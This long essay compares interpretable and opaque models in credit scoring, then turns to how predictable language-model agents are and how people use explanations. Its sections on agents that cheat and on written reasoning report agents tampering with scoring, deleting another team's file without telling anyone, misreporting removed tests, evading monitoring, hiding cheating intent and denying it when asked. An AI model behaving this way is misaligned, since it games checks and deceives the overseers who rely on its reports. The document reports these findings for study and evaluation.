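In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could explain that this was because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. Following the rule and sending them home would have put them in great danger.

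The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar mistakes that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. This kind of model fits a separate curve for each feature's effect and adds up the results. Theirs also included a few terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried. A doctor could easily see the false effect of asthma in the model, along with similar ones for heart disease and chest pain, and remove them.

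Ordinary testing would not have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate. Removing it would have lowered the model's benchmark accuracy, and the drop would have been attributed to interpretability. The same problem can arise in lending. If a bank's staff phone everyone who misses a payment and help them reschedule, those borrowers may default less often than others, and a model could learn to treat a missed payment as a sign of lower risk.

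An auditor could also have found the asthma effect in the neural network by changing a patient's asthma entry and rerunning the model, but only if they had thought to check asthma. With the additive model, a doctor could look through every curve, but still had to recognise which ones made no medical sense. Experiments can test whether readable models help their users as much as this example suggests.

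### Credit data

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, reached an AUC of 0.734. A neural network did substantially better, with an AUC of 0.792. It correctly ranked the defaulter as riskier in about six more of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter.

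The neural network's approval rates were also less equal across groups. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of the other applicants. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. If a lender approved 60% of the other applicants with either model, it would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with logistic regression and 35% with the neural network. Neither model received any sensitive attributes. Even with logistic regression, people in the disadvantaged group who would have repaid were 16.5 percentage points less likely to get a loan than comparable applicants.

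Alcarva then tried to reduce the gap. Reweighing, which makes some past cases count more in training so that group and outcome are no longer linked, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points (about one pair in a hundred). Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, which is both more accurate and more equal than the plain logistic regression. Reweighing also works on logistic regression, so these results don't show that lenders need an opaque model to be fair. But a lender can't assume that choosing a simple model is enough to deal with discrimination.

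A larger study covering more lenders, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Several of the methods were tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A bank gives such a model its records of past loans and a new application, and the model makes a prediction without further training.

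| Model | Average AUC | Average default rate, actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 1.42 percentage points |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | −1.27 percentage points |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.08 percentage points |

TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 datasets. Its lead over CatBoost was much smaller. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that TabPFN-3's AUC is more than 0.01 higher than CatBoost's, and a 43% probability that the two models are practically equal.

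The simple model, logistic regression, did better in the last column. It was almost exactly right on average, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset. This matters little to a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank that used the raw probabilities to decide how much money to reserve for losses would reserve too little. Banks can correct such errors by adjusting the model's probabilities to match past defaults.

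The size of the gap also depends on the data. With only 750 past loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. In another experiment, the researchers removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 had defaulted. Logistic regression then scored 0.689, slightly better than CatBoost's 0.683, though TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718.

These results don't settle how much worse a good interpretable model would perform. Baesens and colleagues didn't include an additive model or a scorecard. Their logistic regression gave each numerical feature a single weight, so an extra $10,000 of income counted as much for a rich applicant as for a poor one. Banks that build scorecards usually avoid this by dividing income into bands and giving each band its own points. For tables with more than 99 columns, the researchers also compressed the columns into mixtures, which would have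 made even the logistic regression hard to read.

Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that a more flexible model predicted defaults on American mortgages better than a traditional one, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change. Baesens and colleagues cite this study as evidence that machine-learned scorecards are especially vulnerable to bias.

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess analyse whether a regulator should restrict lenders to models it can fully understand. They assume that the regulator can learn only a limited amount about a complex model and that the lender's aims differ somewhat from the regulator's. They conclude that the restriction is inefficient if complex models predict well enough and the two sides' aims are not too far apart. The restriction is easier to defend when a lender has strong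 reasons to do something the regulator opposes. They also argue that a regulator learns more from explanations aimed at its specific worry, such as racial disparities, than from a summary of the model's average behaviour.

Their approach requires explanation tools that work. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and researchers from Stanford tested such tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to the predictions, but quality varied and none was best at every task. A lender that buys one therefore has to test it on its own model.

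### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Comparisons outside lending cover more kinds of interpretable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests many methods on four large collections of classification problems. The table gives the average percentage of cases each method classified correctly. An explainable boosting machine is a modern additive model that people can read as a set of curves.

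| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The additive model came within two points of CatBoost on every collection and was practically level with it on two. This supports Rudin's view that linear models are too simple to represent interpretable models in general. But the additive model was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the foundation model. The researchers trained every method on at most 1,600 cases, which probably helped the foundation model, since Baesens and colleagues found that its advantage shrinks with more data.

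Averages also hide how much the gap between interpretable and opaque models varies by dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), which scores models from 0 to 1, logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.716. On another dataset, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A decision tree reached 0.932 on that second dataset, so the problem needed a more flexible model than logistic regression, but not necessarily an opaque one.

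The leading models change quickly. When *TabArena* (2025) appeared in June 2025, conventional neural networks and boosted trees ranked highest. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the foundation models LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular were ahead by November 2026. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces October 2026 results for 142 BeyondArena datasets, in which the ten leading entries were all foundation models and the best linear entry won 25% of its comparisons.

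Rankings exaggerate small differences, because a method can win every comparison by a tiny margin. *TabAbax* therefore also gives a measure that *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as how much lower the best method's error is than a given entry's on each dataset. The average was 29% for the best linear entry and 17% for the best entry from LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. But this compares each entry with whichever method won on that dataset, which nobody knows in advance.

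Loan default is a noisy problem, and the foundation models that now predict it best are neural networks. Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had not made progress on noisy problems, and could not, therefore no longer holds. The comparison on FICO's data predates these models. Her more useful claim, that an interpretable model can match boosted trees on many tabular datasets, has held up much better.

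Eisenberg and colleagues also tried to combine the two kinds of model. Their method uses a foundation model to find up to 400 past cases that resemble the new one, then fits a weighted sum to them. This sum makes the prediction, so its weights are part of the actual calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. The method trailed the foundation model by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

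If Ana's bank used this method, it could show her the calculation that actually produced her score, but not why the foundation model had compared her with those 400 borrowers. If she paid off her van loan, the model might compare her with different people and use different weights, so she couldn't rely on today's calculation to predict next month's score.

A bank might prefer to keep the opaque model and explain it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) supports this by turning explanations back into predictors and measuring how much accuracy they lose. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. Predictions rebuilt from the explanations stayed close to the opaque model's. The study concludes that users can keep the extra accuracy and give up little of what the additive model would have shown them. Rudin's objection to this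 general approach is that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which case is theirs.

### Expert time, computing and upkeep

Interpretable models can have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Rudin accepts that they can take a lot of work, because someone who knows the field has to decide what "readable" means there and construct sensible features. Many organisations have no analysts with that training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

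Computing time is a smaller obstacle for most lenders. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Programs that search for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building programs, but the study limited each method to 300 seconds, so even the slow ones finished in minutes. The additive model had a slight lead in classification, and the other methods' results overlapped so much that nobody could predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do best. An analyst therefore has to try several, which takes more of the analyst's expensive working time.

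A bank can use a foundation model without building and tuning a new model for each product, but it may have to pay for a licence and for the computing behind every prediction. It also depends on the supplier, who may change the model. Baesens and colleagues point out that the bank then has to decide when a change is large enough to require new tests. They add that its staff may not be able to tell whether a prediction reflects the bank's own borrowers or patterns in the tables the supplier used to train the model.

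Simple models with few inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. (This is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is a secret formula that Rudin thinks people could read if its owner published it.)

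People can misread an interpretable model. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that quite different sets of curves in an additive model can describe the same predictions. If every applicant's total debt were exactly twice their credit-card balance, the model could attribute all the risk to the debt, all of it to the card balance, or some to each, without changing its predictions. Real features are rarely linked so exactly, but many are linked closely enough for a loan officer to draw the wrong conclusion from a curve.

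Rudin proposed that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Ana's bank would then have to test a well-made scorecard and an additive model, not just a weak linear model. This would show the bank the difference in accuracy for its own borrowers, which it can't learn from an average over 14 other lenders.

### Images, text and control

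All of this evidence comes from tabular data. The brightness of a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a scorecard that gave points for each pixel would be easy to read but useless. Rudin adds that such problems involve little randomness, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The Rashomon set argument therefore gives less reason to expect a simple model to do as well. Neural networks are far ahead on images and language. She thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but not that a short list of rules could replace those models.

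This also affects lenders that use data from outside the application form. Baesens and colleagues think the main promise of earlier deep learning in credit was its ability to use text, networks of connected borrowers and records that change over time. A bank that compares a scorecard with a neural network on the same ten columns won't learn how much it could gain from using years of transactions. If it tested that too, it would have to check whether any gain came from the opaque model or from the extra data, since an analyst might be able to turn some of those transactions into a few readable features.

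A credit model rates each applicant once, but a controller in a chemical plant acts every few seconds, and each action changes the conditions it faces next. A small error that would barely affect an AUC could build up until the pressure passes a safe limit. An engineer comparing a simple controller with a neural one therefore has to test both on whole sequences of events, including rare faults, and not only on separate past cases.

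## Tests of how predictable language-model agents are

Anyone testing a language-model agent also has to look at whole sequences of actions. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a database, and it chooses its own next step. Ana's bank might use one to compare applicants' payslips with their bank statements, ask for missing documents and enter the figures the credit model will use. Nobody can fully follow how the language model chooses each step, so the bank would have to rely mostly on evidence about what the agent does.

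An average success rate is a poor guide to how predictable a system is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, but two others fail in no obvious pattern. A passenger can avoid winding roads or wait for the fog to lift, but can't plan around failures that seem random.

### Forecasting success case by case

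*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out a research programme for forecasting such failures. It uses the term "validity indicator" for any measurable outcome that people care about, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or how long it takes. A second model, called an assessor, learns from past tests to forecast the indicator for a new case, often before the main system has started on it. The assessor doesn't have to imitate the main system. At the bank, it would estimate the chance that the agent will enter the right income, without predicting which documents the agent will open.

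If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, one version of the programme's definition is

unpredictability = the lowest average of (forecast − outcome)² that any available assessor can reach

The word "available" matters because failures that look random may follow a pattern nobody has found yet. But some unpredictability can be permanent. If an agent succeeds at random on 70% of its attempts at a task, even the best possible forecast, 0.7, has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

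A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so researchers also have to count how much useful work is left after they refuse the cases with poor forecasts. In an experiment from 2022, four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, turned messy text into tidy data. The researchers refused every case to which their assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. For every 1,000 cases, that works out roughly as follows:

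| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 552 | 448 | 55.2% |
| Refused | 8 | 206 | 3.7% |
| Accepted | 544 | 242 | 69.2% |

Almost a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. A stricter cutoff would remove more of these errors but also reject more correct answers.

GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better forecast than the assessor's, but getting it required running the model on every case. Further training can also make a model's confidence less accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that training on human preferences had this effect on GPT-4.

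### How well assessors forecast

People are not very good at forecasting these failures. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from three families on tasks that people had rated for difficulty. The larger models were more accurate overall and usually did better on easier tasks, but they still failed on some easy ones, and there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. Earlier models often avoided answering hard questions, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which people frequently missed. The models tested are now long out of date, and researchers have since asked whether a trained assessor can forecast failures better than people can.

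In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) paired 41 language models with simple assessors that predicted, from the wording of each question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They measured the "predictably valid region", the share of questions on which a user can accept the model's answer while keeping errors below a chosen limit. Most of the assessors did little better than chance. With the best pairs, a user who tolerated 20% errors could accept answers to a good share of the questions, but that share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. A bank that wanted no more than 1% errors would therefore have had to reject nearly all of the model's answers.

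Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better forecasts by describing what each question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions on them. They also rated how hard each answer was to guess. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

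They trained assessors for 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. The table gives the average AUC, which here measures how well the assessor ranked successes above failures.

| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of each question's demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The full text, read by a retrained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Averaged word meanings, coded as numbers | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

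The assessor with readable inputs did as well as the retrained language model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. It also took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model. Even so, its AUC for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the test set had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

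This method gives whoever runs the tests some transparency. They can learn, for instance, that a model struggles with questions that need a lot of specialist knowledge, but not how it reached any particular answer. Each question also had a single answer to mark, while an agent at a bank might take thirty steps and go wrong at any of them.

### Running the same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers, all at Princeton University, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering, where systems must behave consistently as well as perform well on average. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve activities such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another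 benchmark, τ-bench.

They ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their measure of consistent outcomes is

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task and scores 0.04. The bank could work with the consistent agent by learning which 40 tasks to give to its staff. The erratic one would almost always solve a given task at least once in five attempts, but would solve it all five times only 8% of the time.

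Rabanser and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Low for all models; smaller ones were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, make tools fail, rename or reorder data | Most models coped with faults and changed formats, but some did much worse after a harmless rewording |
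| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | Stated confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but did not always separate successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem |

"Predictability" here means only that the agent's own confidence is informative, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of the debate. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the bank decide which files to check. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on the airline tasks. On GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the latest models.

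Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The airline tasks showed moderate gains and GAIA almost none. Princeton's *Key Findings* points out that an agent that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. The bank therefore can't assume that good results with airline refunds will carry over to mortgage files.

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. They accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection partly holds for easier tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score 0.96 for consistency, so inconsistency largely disappears on tasks that new models almost always solve. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already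 have successors.

The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, because the faulty answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly warns that agents' rankings can change with the choice of tasks or judge.

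### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might tamper with the program that scores it or look up the solution online. At a bank, an agent might similarly mark a payslip as verified without opening it.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

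This would help the bank choose a model. But an average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The bank would need to know which is true and, in the second case, whether its own work resembles that scenario.

Measured rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a set of cybersecurity tasks. When Kouremetis's team ran 22 models on 23 such tasks, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The first figure is a share of all logs and the second is a share of successful runs only, but that difference can't explain most of the gap. Cheating can also inflate the success rates that people use as evidence of reliability. In the team's test, the average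 pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when the cheated passes were excluded.

Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and instructions of this kind led four models to cheat more.

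Agents can also behave differently when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the bank tested one agent at a time and then let fifty of them share their work, its tests could badly underestimate how often they would cheat.

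### Whether written reasoning gives transparency

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The developer, and sometimes the customer, can read it. The written reasoning provides the transparency that other neural networks lack, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, but the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These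 models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, the experiment showed that reasoning can look complete and leave out the factor that decided the answer.

Evidence from real work is more mixed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. In one session, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted. Anyone who read the reasoning would have found the problem. In other sessions, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway, so their reasoning was a poor guide to what they would do next.

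Asking an agent afterwards what it did doesn't solve this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) reported a similar effect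 at OpenAI. Researchers there deliberately penalised reasoning about cheating, and the model went on cheating but hid its intent.

So the bank can learn more from finding a problem in the agent's reasoning than from finding none. If the agent writes that it will skip a payslip, the bank has good reason to check that file. Even if the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the bank still has to compare some of the agent's entries with the original documents. The bank should also ask the supplier whether training ever penalised the reasoning, because that affects how far it can rely on reasoning that looks clean.

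### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Tripathy and Buckmann tried on their lending model, to find internal signals of whether a model recognises a person or place. Strengthening the "known" signal for a name the model didn't recognise made it more likely to make up facts about that name, while strengthening the "unknown" signal for a familiar name made it refuse questions it could normally answer. This shows that the signals help cause the behaviour.

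Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps behind individual answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, a correct method taught in school but not the method it had used.

The same researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also works on a simplified copy of the model, so a step in the copy may not match a step in the original. So reading internal activity can confirm that a particular mechanism exists and affects the output, but it doesn't give a complete list of mechanisms. If researchers found no signal for race in the bank's agent, the bank still couldn't conclude that the agent ignores race.

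A model's internal activity may help forecast its performance even when nobody understands that activity. Pacchiardi and colleagues allow assessors to use a model's internal response to a question, though their own simple assessors didn't. An assessor that learned to recognise internal signs of likely failure would make the agent's performance more predictable, without necessarily making the agent more transparent to the bank or to Ana.

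### When the model changes

All of this evidence is about particular versions of models, which suppliers often replace. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term "update opacity" for cases where the same input gives a different output after an update and even expert users can't say why. It can arise because nobody recorded what changed, because users can't access the record, or because the record is too technical or too long for them to use.

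An update can cause trouble even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose the bank's agent enters the correct income in 900 of 1,000 test files. A new version gets 930 right, because it corrects 70 of the old mistakes and makes 40 new ones. The loan officers have learned to double-check the kinds of files that the old version got wrong, perhaps those of people with two jobs. They have no reason to check the 40 files that only the new version gets wrong. An assessor trained on the old version's mistakes would miss those errors too.

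The bank can find those 40 files by running both versions on the same cases, even if it can't explain why the results differ. It could also refuse an update that gets too many cases wrong that the old version handled correctly, as Ferrario and Hatherley note in discussing "update compatibility". This requires access to both versions, and a bank that rents its model may lose access to the old one when the supplier withdraws it.

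Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds so that users learn of a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, because users notified of every change would soon stop reading the notices. They argue that the European Union's AI Act does not solve the problem by itself. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must repeat their assessment after a "substantial modification", but many permitted updates don't meet that definition and can still change how people should read the outputs.

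Updates can also make decisions harder for applicants to predict. Ana might check the bank's website in March, see that paying off her van would get her the mortgage, and pay it off by June. If the bank has changed its model by then, the answer she relied on may no longer hold. The bank could protect her by honouring each answer for a fixed period, whichever version it is using when she applies.

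## Experiments and surveys on how people use explanations

Ana's bank may rely on its loan officers to catch mistakes that its tests missed, and it could give them a model they can read or an explanation of each score. Researchers have run many experiments to see whether people given this information notice mistakes. Seeing how a model works usually helps less than the bank would hope, and sometimes it makes people worse at correcting errors.

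### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most had help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions.

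Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this odd combination, so its prediction was $700,000 higher than it would have been with one bathroom.

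People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though they would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model instead of adjusting its figures. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't, and three more experiments tested why.

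| Experiment | What was new | How people who saw the weights did at correcting the model's big mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | – | Worse |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Worse |
| 3 (1,000 people) | People gave their own estimates before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 (800 people) | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

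Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, because pointing out the unusual combination removed the difference. A bank could likewise ask officers for their own view before showing them the score, and flag applications unlike those in its records.

The weights did help the researchers, who could see from them that extra bathrooms would mislead the model and designed the test around that. Doctors could also spot the false effect of asthma in the readable pneumonia model. An auditor with a week to look for faults is in much the same position as those researchers and doctors, but a loan officer with two hundred files a day is more like the participants. The participants were laypeople doing one simple task, though, and professionals might do better.

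### Clinicians and biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals in a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

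For most patients, the clinicians also saw a model's ratings. Some of these came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also got heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The gain of about two points from adding heat maps to a biased model could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they did not bring accuracy back to its level without a model.

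The heat maps for the model that relied on age contained visible evidence of the fault. They highlighted areas outside the lungs, including bones, because low bone density is a sign of old age. To use this evidence, a clinician had to work out that the model was responding to age and that age was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

People can also rely too much on advice that comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures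 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

### People and AI combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

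People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI did alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69% accurate. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

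Neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference to these results. Ana's bank has a network that forecasts repayment better than its officers do. Based on these averages, the bank should expect forecasts to get somewhat worse if officers can overrule the network, even if they get explanations. The bank may still want officers to have that power for other reasons, such as correcting an income that a clerk has mistyped. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular bank.

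Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and found a possible reason explanations had helped so little. In a typical experiment, people worked through 30 cases in one session and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30).

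The second figure comes from only 24 results and is not clearly different from zero. None of the researchers had assigned feedback at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, the idea is plausible, because people need to see many explanations turn out right or wrong before they can learn which ones to believe.

Loan officers can't easily learn this way, because loan outcomes arrive late, if at all. The bank could partly make up for this by training them on old loans, showing them the network's score and explanation first and then whether the borrower repaid.

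### Recent trials with professionals

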